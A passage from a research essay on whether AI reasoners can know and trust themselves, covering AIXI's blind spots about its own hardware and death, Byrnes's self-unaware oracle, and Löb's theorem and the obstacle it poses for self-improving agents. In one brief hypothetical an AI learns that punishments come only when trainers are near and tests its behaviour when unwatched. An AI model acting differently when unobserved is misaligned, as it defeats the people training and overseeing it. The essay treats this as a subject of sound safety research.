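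One fix the defender suggests in *the problem with aixi* is a scanner that reads the state of AIXI's own transistors and adds it to AIXI's observations. The critic answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings without ever considering that damage to those transistors could corrupt its memory or choices.

The defender also proposes training AIXI to avoid danger, for instance by giving it low rewards when it goes near a cliff. AIXI generalises extremely well, so after training on eight deadly things it should recognise a ninth. The critic accepts that AIXI would predict the small punishments. But it might also notice that they come only when a human hand is close to the punishment button, and test whether the cliff is still unpleasant when nobody is there. It might even suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom. AIXI would have learned how its trainers behave without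 learning what a fall does to a computer.

Another suggestion is to add death to AIXI's hypotheses, for example as a special signal that repeats for ever. The critic replies that for any program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then switches to "death", there is a shorter program that reproduces the same history and continues without it. The shorter program gets more weight, and AIXI, having never died, has no evidence favouring the longer one.

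Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that AIXI already has something like a concept of death. The probabilities it assigns to its next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of its programs stop producing output. If it gives 60 per cent to one observation, 30 per cent to another and nothing to any other, the authors interpret the missing 10 per cent as AIXI's estimate of the probability that it will die, meaning that it will receive no further observations and take no further actions. They proved that, for an agent maximising reward, death is equivalent to entering a state in which every future reward is zero.

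Whether AIXI seeks or avoids death then depends on the range of its rewards. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its true environment will try to avoid death if rewards run from 0 to 1, because death brings the lowest possible reward. Subtracting the same amount from every reward ordinarily doesn't change what an agent does, but if the designers subtract 1 here, rewards run from −1 to 0, so death brings the highest possible reward and the agent will seek it.

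They also proved that AIXI becomes ever more confident that it will survive, whatever the true danger. This happens because an agent that is still alive has only ever seen itself survive. Suppose an agent initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that it is perfectly safe and that it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step. After it has survived 20 steps, the probability of the dangerous hypothesis has dropped from 50 to about 11 per cent, since only 12 in 100 agents would survive that long if it were true. AIXI doesn't necessarily conclude that nothing could kill it, however, because it may still expect death from actions it has never taken.

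A person in the same position has seen or heard of other people dying and knows that she is built as they were, so she concludes that an anvil would kill her too. The critic in *the problem with aixi* makes this the main contrast with AIXI, which could watch any number of other computers break and still have no reason to class itself with them. The result about missing probability therefore weakens the claim that AIXI can't represent its own death, but it doesn't show that AIXI could link its death to the destruction of a particular machine.

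Some readers of the dialogue thought the problem would matter little in practice. One asked whether anybody was intelligent before neuroscience, and another said that such mistakes would have maimed or killed his children if their parents had not watched them. A commenter who had discussed the matter with Hutter reported Hutter's view that an agent can observe itself acting. When it writes on paper, its camera shows the hand and the pen. AIXI would use such observations to model most of its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its choices.

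That exception may not matter for anvils. Another commenter imagined AIXI running on several machines in different places. Whenever someone destroyed one, AIXI would find that it could no longer see or do anything there, and would learn to protect the rest. It would only need to know that losing machines reduces what it can do, not that the machines do its thinking.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example where the part that makes the choices matters more. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms can corrupt its memory and make it misbehave. A sensible robot would learn to avoid those rooms. AIXI would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. It would not learn that radiation changes its choices, however often its plans failed, because it plans its own choices rather than predicting them.

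In an earlier example, a box destroys the prizes inside it if the agent heats up by thinking too hard. Wyeth thinks this example makes AIXI look worse than it is, because a practical approximation to AIXI that controlled which calculations ran on its hardware would learn that some of them led to heat and lost prizes. AIXI can thus learn the effects of its choices, including choices about calculation, but not their causes.

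Although AIXI has the highest possible score for general intelligence and no representation of itself, it is not a clear counterexample to the parity claim. The score averages over environments that can affect the agent only through its observations and rewards. None of them can irradiate its memory or crush its processor, so understanding such damage would not raise the score. AIXI also fails Christiano's strict standard for a human-level reasoner, since a person could estimate the chance that radiation will spoil a robot's next decision and AIXI couldn't estimate that chance in its own case. AIXI does show that a precise and widely respected definition of general intelligence can leave out reasoning about oneself altogether.

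Researchers have tried to repair the design. Wyeth and Hutter studied a version, joint AIXI, that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. They proved that for some sequences of actions, it fails to learn even an environment that repeats each action back to it. Adjusting its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn every environment that involves no chance. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make the unadjusted version fail. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines an agent called Self-AIXI that is uncertain about both its environment and its own way of choosing. Adding a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about machines of its own kind, can include the agent among its own hypotheses.

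A repaired agent may have new difficulties. Wyeth describes one that is an excellent swimmer and wants to swim to another island. Because it treats its future actions as uncertain, it can't be sure it will swim once it has jumped in, so it may never jump. An agent that planned the whole trip, as AIXI does, would jump at once, but it could not account for anything that might interfere with its choices on the way.

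### Knowing about a machine without knowing that one is it

In a 1979 essay, the philosopher John Perry argued that a thought about oneself, as oneself, is not the same as any thought about someone picked out by description. He told of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack so that he could tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker each time Perry went round the counter, but he never caught up. Then he realised that the torn sack was in his own trolley. He had known all along that some shopper was spilling sugar, but he stopped to deal with the sack only once he knew that he was that shopper.

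A machine could be in the same position even if it had a perfect description of itself. Suppose two identical computers, numbers 7 and 8, run the same program in the same building. Each has the full text of the program and the plans of the building, and knows that a technician will switch off number 7 at noon. Number 7 knows everything about number 7 except that it is number 7, so it doesn't know whether to save its work. Studying its program won't help, since number 8 has the same one. It needs an observation that only one of them could make, such as seeing the number painted on the wall in front of its camera.

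In 2019, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed deliberately building a system that cannot reason about itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns to predict data, such as everything on the internet, and answers questions but takes no other actions. Its model of the world contains no concept of "me". If it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from news reports that the supercomputer hosts an AI project and predict what the project will do, but it will not conclude that it is the project. Byrnes reasoned that no amount of information about the world from the outside would give the system a first-person point of view.

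Byrnes hoped that such an oracle would be safe, because it could not plan to protect itself or manipulate people if it did not know it existed. He also expected it to be useful. Users could ask it for the most likely course of events in which someone discovers a cure for cancer, then carry out the research themselves. It could even help design its own successor if users described the oracle in the third person and asked how scientists might improve it.

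The oracle would then have self-description, in that it could describe the system it in fact is, and some ability to judge a successor. But it would not know that it is the system it describes, so it could not use this knowledge to correct its own answers. Suppose newspapers report that the oracle in Mexico overrates new drugs by 20 percentage points. A reasoner that knew it was that oracle could lower its next estimate from 70 per cent to 50. Byrnes's oracle could report the finding accurately and still answer 70. Its users could get the corrected estimate by asking it how likely a drug is to work if the oracle in Mexico gives it 70 per cent.

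Byrnes's oracle can include the machine it runs on in its model of the world without identifying that machine as itself. AIXI, by contrast, represents its own actions separately, but none of the worlds it considers contains a machine that produces them.

The oracle also shows that good estimates aren't enough for the estimation argument. A system could estimate the value of every possible successor as well as a person can and still be unable to choose, because it didn't know which machine's actions it controls. No list of facts about machines includes this knowledge, however long the list or good the estimates. Christiano's A presumably has it, since A is an agent with options.

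Byrnes called his post preliminary brainstorming, and he later corrected two of its claims. He had suggested that any system that takes an input, runs a fixed calculation and gives an output is self-unaware, but he decided that this didn't fit his own definition. He had also given an example of a self-unaware system, an ideal predictor that searches all computable programs for the one that best fits the internet. He later accepted that the program it found might have a concept of itself, even if the search did not.

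The main objection came from a commenter, who pointed out that a system that predicts the world often does better if it knows that it affects the world. Training that rewards good predictions may therefore favour a self-model even if nobody asked for one. The commenter thought that two of Byrnes's examples, a future version of the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm modelled on the human cortex, could both turn out to be self-aware, and said the second sounded like a description of a human being. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably avoid many dangers, but saw no way to build one or to tell in advance whether a system was one.

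Byrnes replied that to connect itself with the world, a system has to know both what it is doing, for instance that it has just written a 0 in a certain place, and what happened as a result. He proposed withholding the first kind of information by keeping records of the system's own operations out of its model of the world. This is an engineering problem, and he thought engineers might be able to prove they had solved it.

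The proof would cover only the channels the engineers had thought of. A commenter objected that the boundary between a program and the physical world exists only in our models, since a running program also uses electricity, produces heat and can affect other programs. A self-unaware system that published its answers would also leave a trail, much as Perry did. Its phrases and mistakes would appear in the news it read later, and a good predictor could exploit their similarity to what it was about to write.

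### Whether narrowness can survive generality

Many existing programs reason well in one area and have no description of themselves. A chess engine compares board positions, which don't describe the computer it runs on. Byrnes remarked in the discussion of his proposal that an ingenious chess move is, physically, just another random activation of transistors. The engine could play better than any human without being able to represent the fact that it is playing.

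Such programs can behave as though they had information they lack. One of Byrnes's commenters recalled a program that won a competition by claiming so much of the computer's memory that rival programs on the same machine had none left. It had no information about the other programs. It had presumably found an action that led to winning and repeated it, which requires no self-description. Self-interested behavior is therefore weak evidence that a program has a model of itself.

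A theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs. Given the axioms of plane geometry, it proves facts about triangles, not about provers. A prover for Peano arithmetic can use Gödel's coding to express claims about its own proofs, so if it proves nothing about itself, that is because no user has asked it to. If a user does ask it to prove that its own proofs are reliable, Löb's theorem implies that it can't, provided its axioms are consistent.

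None of these programs is a general-purpose reasoner, so none is a counterexample to the parity claim. One could be developed into a counterexample if developers could keep widening its abilities while excluding the program itself from the subjects it reasons about. Suppose they extend a chess engine until it can write software, diagnose faulty computers and forecast the profits of technology companies. The engine is itself software, the computer it runs on may develop a fault, and the company that sells it makes profits. Each new subject includes some facts about the engine, and the developers would have to remove those facts one by one.

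The developers could try to block the text of the system's program. But a filter that looked for exact matches would miss a copy with renamed variables or a version in another programming language. A filter could instead look for any program that behaves like the system's own, but no filter can do this reliably, because logicians have proved that no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike. The developers could block all programs that look at all similar, but the system would then be poor at reasoning about software, one of the subjects it was supposed to master.

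Removing facts about the system from ordinary text would be at least as difficult. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* had worked for a company that stripped personal details from its customer data. The result met the European legal standard, yet the company later found that it could still narrow any customer's identity to about three people. A widely used AI system would leave many more traces than a customer, in news reports, research papers, complaints and software written with its help.

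As a system becomes more general, it therefore becomes harder to keep it ignorant of facts about itself without making it worse at other things. Generality is less of an obstacle to the gap Byrnes had in mind, in which the system knows the facts but not that they are about itself. Developers can let the system learn about every subject and withhold only the records that would let it recognise its own operations. This is easier with a system that only answers questions than with one that acts. Byrnes thought that a self-unaware agent would start modelling itself at once and adjust its behaviour to the model, and he knew of no way to prevent this.

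## Why a logical reasoner cannot prove itself trustworthy

A reasoner may have its whole program, know that the program is its own, and still be unable to show that its conclusions are true. Logicians know fairly precisely when this limit applies to reasoners that rely on proof. It depends on how much the reasoner knows about its own beliefs, and a reasoner can be excellent at logic while knowing nothing about what it believes.

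### Logical skill without self-knowledge

In *Logicians Who Reason about Themselves* (1986), the logician Raymond Smullyan ranked imaginary reasoners by how much they know about their own beliefs. They all believe every statement that is true because of its logical form, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". They also follow *modus ponens*, so a reasoner that believes P and "if P then Q" also believes Q. In the table, BP stands for "I believe P", the arrow means "if … then", and each type keeps the abilities of those above it.

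| Type | What the reasoner can do | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason perfectly with "and", "or", "not" and "if" | |
| 2 | Believe that its own beliefs follow modus ponens | It believes B(P → Q) → (BP → BQ) |
| 3 | Notice each of its beliefs | If it believes P, it believes BP |
| 4 | Believe that it notices each of its beliefs | It believes BP → BBP |

A type 1 reasoner can believe that it is raining and also believe that it doesn't believe this. These beliefs don't contradict each other, because "it is raining" and "I believe that it is raining" are unrelated statements in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". A type 3 reasoner with the same beliefs would contradict itself, because it would notice its belief about the rain and so believe both that it had the belief and that it lacked it.

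A reasoner can therefore, in principle, have logical skill without self-knowledge. But a type 1 reasoner is far from general-purpose. It need not even know that 2 + 2 = 4, because that isn't true by logical form alone.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, recalls that Smullyan saw a complete parallel between reasoners that believe statements and formal systems that prove them. If "believes" is replaced with "proves", Peano arithmetic is of type 4. This self-knowledge doesn't have to be added separately, because Gödel's coding turns facts about proofs into facts about numbers, and a system that can prove enough about numbers can prove these facts about its own proofs. So far this fits the parity claim, since a stronger general reasoner also knows more about itself. The difficulty comes when a type 4 reasoner tries to add the belief that its beliefs are true.

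### Löb's theorem

Logicians write □P for "the system proves P". Three conditions on □ correspond to the abilities that separate Smullyan's type 4 from type 1:

- *Necessitation*: if the system proves P, it also proves □P.
- *Distribution*: the system proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- *Introspection*: the system proves □P → □□P.

The statement □P → P means "if the system proves P, then P is true". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that if a system meets the three conditions and can express claims about itself, it proves □P → P only when it also proves P. A sound system of this kind therefore can't prove □P → P for every P, even though every such statement is true.

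A puzzle adapted from Smullyan gives the idea of the proof. A patient knows that a certain cure will work if he comes to believe that it will. He visits an island where every native is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A native tells him: "If you ever believe that I am a knight, the cure will work." The patient, who is a type 4 reasoner, thinks it through:

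"Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he told me, and I will also notice that I believe he is a knight. From these two beliefs, I will conclude that the cure will work, and so it will work. So if I ever believe he is a knight, the cure will work. That is what he told me, so he told the truth and is a knight. Now I believe he is a knight, so the cure will work."

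The patient started out knowing only that believing in the cure would make it work, and ended up believing in it. In arithmetic, the diagonal lemma described earlier takes the native's place. For any statement P, it supplies a sentence L that is equivalent to "if the system proves L, then P". Once the system has proved line 1 below, it can prove the rest.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
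| 1 | □P → P | The starting assumption |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → P) | Diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Necessitation and distribution, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Distribution, applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Introspection |
| 6 | □L → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → P | Lines 6 and 1 |
| 8 | L | Lines 7 and 2 |
| 9 | □L | Necessitation, applied to line 8 |
| 10 | P | Lines 7 and 9 |

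Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, shows how strong Löb's theorem is. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, but nearly every mathematician would accept the claim "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", which seems much weaker. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove this claim only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

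Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "the system does not prove 0 = 1", which means that the system is consistent. If the system could prove this statement, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1, and it would be inconsistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency.

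Its makers can't fix this by adding □P → P as an axiom for every P. *AI reflection problem*, a forum post that followed a talk by Yudkowsky at the 2011 Singularity Summit, explains why. If □ refers to the enlarged system, line 1 of the derivation is available for every P, so line 10 follows for every P, and the system proves everything, including 0 = 1.

### Building a successor on proof alone

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to agents in their paper on tiling. Suppose an agent trades electricity to raise money for a hospital. It makes a trade only after proving that the trade will not lose money, using Peano arithmetic and some axioms about the market. On a typical day it earns about 1,000 dollars. It now considers handing the work to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same formal system.

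The agent can read the successor's program and prove that the successor will make a trade only if it has proved the trade safe. But to approve the successor, the agent needs to prove that the successor's trades will in fact be safe. To do this, it also needs to prove, for each possible trade, "if the system proves that this trade is safe, then it is safe". This statement has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove it only for trades that it can already prove safe.

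The problem arises with trades that would lose money, because the agent would have to show that the successor will never find a proof that such a trade is safe. But an inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that there is even one statement the system can't prove would also show that it is consistent. The agent can't rule out that the successor will ruin the hospital, even though that could happen only if the axioms both agents use were contradictory.

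If only ten trades were possible, the agent could examine each one in advance and build a successor that chose among those it had found safe. This approach fails when the agent needs a successor that can respond to prices nobody has seen yet with trades the agent has not thought of. Fallenstein and Soares discuss this kind of successor in *Vingean Reflection*.

The agent's own future raises the same difficulty, because tomorrow's version of the agent will also act on proofs in the same system. A participant in the 2013 discussion called an offer of ten dollars for the agent's own destruction the prototypical case. Suppose the agent always takes the option with the highest return it can prove, and someone offers to give the hospital ten dollars if the agent lets itself be switched off for good. Accepting provably brings in ten dollars. Refusing would probably bring in 1,000 dollars tomorrow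 and as much again on most days after that, but only if the agent's future trades are safe, which it can't prove. So it takes the ten dollars, even though an observer who trusts arithmetic can see that refusing would be far better.

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes an endless line of agents. Each can quit, explode, or continue, which passes the decision to the next agent. An agent should continue if none of its successors will explode, and otherwise quit. Each agent goes through a list of actions and possible results in a fixed order, and takes the first action for which it can prove the listed result. If arithmetic were inconsistent, an agent could prove anything, so it would take the first action on its list. An agent can't rule out this inconsistency, so if its successor's list begins with exploding, it can't prove that the successor won't explode. It therefore quits, even though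 the successor would not have exploded.

The agents do trust one another if continuing comes first on every list, because of Löb's theorem. Let P be "every agent continues". Peano arithmetic can show that if it proves P, each agent will find the proof and continue, which makes P true. It therefore proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Ahrenbach notes that Critch used a version of the theorem to design programs that read one another's code and cooperate. The argument works only because a proof of P would make P true, much as belief made the cure work. A proof that an electricity trade is safe has no such effect on prices, and even in the model, the agents lose their trust if one item moves up a list.

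### Why the obvious ways round fall short

An agent doesn't need to believe in its own soundness to act on its own proofs. When it finds a proof that a trade is safe, it makes the trade because its makers built it to. It can treat its successor's proofs the same way if the successor shows it each one. As a commenter on *AI reflection problem* explained, for any particular list of lines and any statement P, the system can prove "if this list is a proof of P, then P", since it can check the list. But it can't prove the general claim that covers all the proofs the successor might find, and it has to decide whether to build the successor before any of those proofs exist.

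Checking each proof as it arrives may be enough for some purposes. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, argues for software that can modify itself only if every modification carries a proof. One can then prove properties of the whole system even though its program can change as it runs. However, something must check every modification, and whoever runs the system has to trust that checker.

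The agent could also aim for less than a guarantee and prove only that its successor proves exactly the same statements as it does. Wei Dai had suggested this years before the forum post. The proof is trivial if the two use the same formal system, but it shows only that the successor is as good as its maker. That doesn't help unless the maker already assumes that its own system is consistent. The agent could adopt a rule of acting as though its system is consistent. One commenter pointed out that it could then copy its theorem prover but not the rule, because it still couldn't prove that actions that are good *if* the system is consistent are actually good.

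Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it finds a proof that the new version will do better. It makes a similar comparison, between a proposed version of itself and the present one, and so avoids some of the difficulty. The same commenter thought this left an odd asymmetry, since the machine would turn itself into certain agents but would not build the same agents as separate replacements. Another commenter doubted that the machine would find even one suitable proof in a complicated environment, and suspected that Löb's theorem was only one of many obstacles.

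A third idea is to keep the belief in soundness outside the formal system, as a mathematician who uses Peano arithmetic might believe that it is sound without adding this as an axiom. If the belief doesn't influence the agent's choices, the agent will still take the ten dollars. If it does, the agent is in effect reasoning with the original system plus the belief. It can then approve a successor that uses the original system alone, but not one that also shares the belief, because the belief covers only the original system. So it still can't trust a copy of itself.

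### The descending chain and the procrastination paradox

That last case suggests a limited repair. Call Peano arithmetic System 0. System 1 is System 0 plus the axiom that everything System 0 proves is true. System 2 adds the same axiom about System 1, and so on. None of these systems can prove its own soundness, but each can prove the soundness of the systems below it. An agent that uses System 3 can therefore approve a successor that uses System 2, which can approve one that uses System 1.

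Each generation has one fewer axiom than the one before. A successor may be faster and better informed than its maker, but no amount of speed lets it prove some true statements that its maker could prove, including that the successor's own system is consistent. The agent that uses System 0 is last in the line and can't approve anything as strong as itself.

The makers also have to choose the number of generations at the start, so a hundred self-modifications require a System 100. They could begin with a system that contains the axioms of all the numbered systems and can prove each of them trustworthy. But its successor would have to use a particular numbered system, which would limit the number of generations after it. A fixed number of improvements, each made by a logically weaker agent than the last, is a poor result for a project that aims at open-ended self-improvement.

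Researchers therefore looked for ways to let an agent trust a successor that is just as strong. The strongest forms of this trust lead to contradiction, by Löb's theorem. Some weaker forms avoid contradiction but allow a failure that Yudkowsky called the *procrastination paradox*.

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day it leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later version of itself will press it, and otherwise it presses the button. Suppose also that it trusts that anything tomorrow's version proves is true. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will either press the button or leave it alone after proving that a later version will press it. Since the agent trusts that proof, it concludes that a later version will press the button in either case, and leaves it alone. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button.

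Each of these agents has proved that a later agent will press the button, which is false, so the system they use is unsound. It may still be consistent, because no single day disproves the claim that the button will be pressed later. An outsider who checked the system for contradictions would find none.

The descending chain avoids this flaw because the loss of strength that makes it unattractive also limits how many times the agents can put off pressing the button. If Monday's agent uses System 3, it leaves the button to Tuesday's agent, which uses System 2 and leaves it to Wednesday's, which uses System 1 and leaves it to Thursday's. Thursday's agent uses System 0 and can't prove that any later agent will press the button, so it presses the button itself.

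Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented part of this theory in HOL4, a theorem prover for verifying software and mathematics. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015) describes their implementation of a version of the principle "if the system proves P, then P". They built a mathematical model of HOL4's logic inside that logic. Everything the logic proves is true in the model, and they showed how to ensure that a statement means the same inside the model as outside it.

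The construction needs a *large cardinal*, a set so big that the logic can't prove it exists, so Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume it does. With this assumption, the prover can certify proofs in the original logic, but not proofs in the logic with the assumption added, because Löb's theorem applies to the software too. They also showed how an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions would support a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. Their work is useful to engineers because it lists the assumptions explicitly, so a user can inspect them, but it doesn't remove the obstacle.

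### Escaping by knowing less

Löb's theorem applies only to systems that meet its conditions, so it may not apply to a weaker system. From the 1990s on, the logician Dan Willard built systems of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. He took subtraction and division as basic operations, and neither produces a number larger than its inputs. His systems can check particular sums and products, but they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product, and some can't prove that every pair has a sum.

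This blocks the derivation because proofs have code numbers, and longer proofs have larger ones. Peano arithmetic establishes introspection by proving that any proof of P can be turned into a proof that P is provable. The new proof is longer, so its number is much larger. A system that can't prove that numbers keep growing can't prove that this larger number exists, so, roughly speaking, it can't complete the step from □P to □□P. Willard's systems can still express statements about their own proofs, and he showed that they remain consistent when they assert their own consistency (for one particular way of writing proofs).

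Here a reasoner with less general power can certify more about itself, the reverse of what the parity claim might suggest. But the gain is small. Consistency is weaker than soundness, and the electricity trader needed soundness, because it had to know that its successor's conclusions were true. A system's proof of its own consistency is also poor evidence for anyone who doubts that consistency, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that it is consistent. It would also be strange to call an agent a human-level reasoner if it could work out that 40 crates of 25 apples hold 1,000 apples but couldn't prove that any two whole numbers have a product.

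Ahrenbach tried to avoid the problem without giving up arithmetic, by changing what the reasoner knows about its own knowledge. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists often describe ideal reasoners with formal logics of knowledge or belief. The most popular logic of knowledge, S5, includes the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, which is □P → P with "knows" in place of "proves". Its axioms also imply introspection, which means that an agent that knows P knows that it knows P. Ahrenbach points out that S5 fails once the agent can think about sentences that refer to themselves. Given the first axiom, Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement, true or false. The most popular logic of belief fails similarly, because it combines introspection with the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction.

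Defenders of these logics could exclude self-referential sentences, but Ahrenbach objects that humans understand such sentences and that any advanced artificial agent will too. Ahrenbach also wants to keep the axiom that knowledge is true, which nearly all of Western philosophy accepts. The proposed logics instead drop introspection, so their agent sometimes knows something without knowing that it knows it. One of them replaces introspection with the weaker axiom that the agent believes P only if, as far as it can tell, it might know P. Löb's theorem no longer follows, so in Smullyan's terms, the reasoner can hold that its knowledge is true by giving up some of its self-knowledge.

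Ahrenbach's logics still face a simpler paradox. Let N be the sentence "the agent does not know N". If the agent knew N, then N would be true, because only true sentences can be known, and so the agent would not know N. Therefore the agent does not know N. That conclusion is N itself, so the logic has proved N. These logics retain necessitation, under which the agent knows whatever the logic proves. So the agent knows N, which is a contradiction.

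This argument, a version of what philosophers call the knower paradox, uses only necessitation and the axiom that knowledge is true, so dropping introspection doesn't prevent it. The new logics avoid Löb's theorem, but they still can't handle all the self-referential sentences that Ahrenbach thinks a logic for human-like reasoners should allow. The paradox doesn't arise for belief alone, because the logics don't assume that beliefs are true. This suggests that, in general, a reasoner can safely hold beliefs that might be false but runs into paradox when it has to be certain that it is never wrong.

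### What an outsider can prove

Someone else may be able to prove what a reasoner can't prove about itself. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025, revised 2026) use this difference to prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and a human-level reasoner at once. They call a system *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume it is accurate, for whatever reason. It is a *human-level reasoner* if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

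In the simplest case, the system is asked whether a given program always finishes, and it always gives some answer. The proof uses a contrary program like the one described earlier. This one runs forever if the system answers that it finishes, and stops at once if the system answers anything else. An accurate system therefore can't answer that the program finishes, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove this, but the system can never give that answer.

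Panigrahy and Sharan extended the result to systems that answer partly at random and to problems about planning a series of moves. They also gave a version with a time limit, in which the system must decide whether one point in a network is reachable from another. An accurate system must either take almost as many steps as the network has points or answer "don't know", even though people who trust it have a short proof that the point is unreachable. Training a new system to handle the troublesome program doesn't help, because someone can write another program that consults the new system.

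They also relaxed accuracy to rough calibration, which lets the system's stated probabilities be off by up to 25 percentage points. For any such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99 per cent, yet the system always abstains on it. Allowing some error in the probabilities therefore does not avoid the problem, at least for programs designed to use the system's own answers against it.

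The human in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof has no special mental ability. The system could go through the same argument and conclude "if I am accurate, this program finishes". The human can drop the "if" only because the human is allowed to assume that the system is accurate, and because the program does not react to anything the human says. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's work that humans can do something machines can't, and critics have long replied that humans can't be certain of their own soundness either. Panigrahy and Sharan distance themselves from Lucas and Penrose and claim only that the three properties conflict.

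The argument also works with a person in the AI system's place. Suppose a contrary program reacted to the answers of a person who always answered and was never wrong. Anyone who trusted her could prove that the program finishes, but she couldn't correctly say so. Likewise, a second AI system that trusted the first could do what the human does in the original argument. The result therefore shows a difference between judging oneself and judging someone else, which applies to people as well as AI systems. Under the paper's definition, an accurate person whom others trust would not count as a human-level reasoner.

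### The one statement that is missing

Löb's theorem establishes only a narrow inability. Peano arithmetic still proves a great deal about itself, including the three conditions and Löb's theorem for its own proofs, and the statement that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. It has infinitely many axioms, but each proof uses only finitely many of them, and for each finite list of its axioms, Peano arithmetic proves that the list is consistent. It can therefore prove the consistency of the axioms used in any single proof, but not the general statement that all such lists are consistent.

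That statement matters to an agent that acts only on proof, such as the electricity trader. The trader is competent at arithmetic, at markets and at most facts about itself, yet it still throws away its future for ten dollars. If someone built such an agent, and it was as good as a human at everything else, it would be a counterexample to the parity claim. But it would also be a bad estimator, because it couldn't say how likely its trades were to be safe tomorrow, whereas a person would look at its record and say that the chance was very high. Under Christiano's strict standard it isn't a human-level reasoner, and it fails as much because it refuses to act on anything less than proof as because it is ignorant of itself.

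Humans can't prove the missing statement either. Mathematicians have proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but only by using assumptions that Peano arithmetic doesn't contain, which they trust because they seem plausible and have led to no known contradiction. No one has proved that human reasoning as a whole is sound, and given how often people are wrong, no one should expect to. People still turn down ten dollars for their lives, because they rely on their own judgement without demanding proof. An artificial agent could do the same. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, although he did not show that such agents would trust their successors (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025, *Understanding Trust*).

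## Trusting oneself by estimate instead of proof

An agent that acts on estimates only needs a good idea of how often its conclusions are true, which it can get from its track record. It doesn't need to prove that they are always true. Christiano uses this idea in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* when he compares an agent's own judgement with a wise peer's opinion. Several formal results since 2013 bear on whether a reasoner can trust itself in this way without contradicting itself.

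### One's own judgement as evidence

Suppose a good doctor tells his friend that a mole on her arm is harmless. She becomes more confident that it is, but changes her mind if a laboratory then finds cancer cells in it. Her trust in him is not what Christiano calls *monotonic*, which would require her to believe him whatever else she learned. A proof system that accepted "if I prove P, then P is true" for every P would have monotonic trust in itself, and Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent system of the usual kind. Christiano thinks a reasoner can do without monotonic trust.

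Christiano's example is the sentence X, "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". Suppose a reasoner gives X a probability of 49% and then learns that it has done so. This implies that X is true, so the reasoner comes to believe X. Christiano compares this with learning "I assign Y a probability of 49%; also Y", after which the reasoner believes Y and its earlier 49% no longer matters. In both cases new evidence replaces an earlier opinion, and X is unusual only because the evidence is the opinion itself.

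The example works only if X is about the probability the reasoner assigns it at a particular time, such as noon. The reasoner assigns 49 per cent at noon, learns this a minute later, and raises its probability to nearly 100 per cent. X stays true because the noon figure hasn't changed. If X were about the reasoner's current probability, raising it would make X false, the reasoner would have to lower it again, and the probability would never settle. Treating one's own judgement as evidence therefore explains how to revise a past opinion, but not what probability to give a sentence about its own current probability.

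### A probability function that describes itself

In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski published a proof that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. Logicians usually respond by discussing the truth of one language in a second, richer language, or by treating some sentences as neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who instead gave sentences probabilities. They showed that a language can contain a function P that gives the probability of each of its sentences, including sentences about P.

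P obeys a *reflection principle*. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

If a reasoner gives rain a probability of 0.7, for example, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It can be certain of any interval around 0.7, however narrow, but the principle doesn't make it certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

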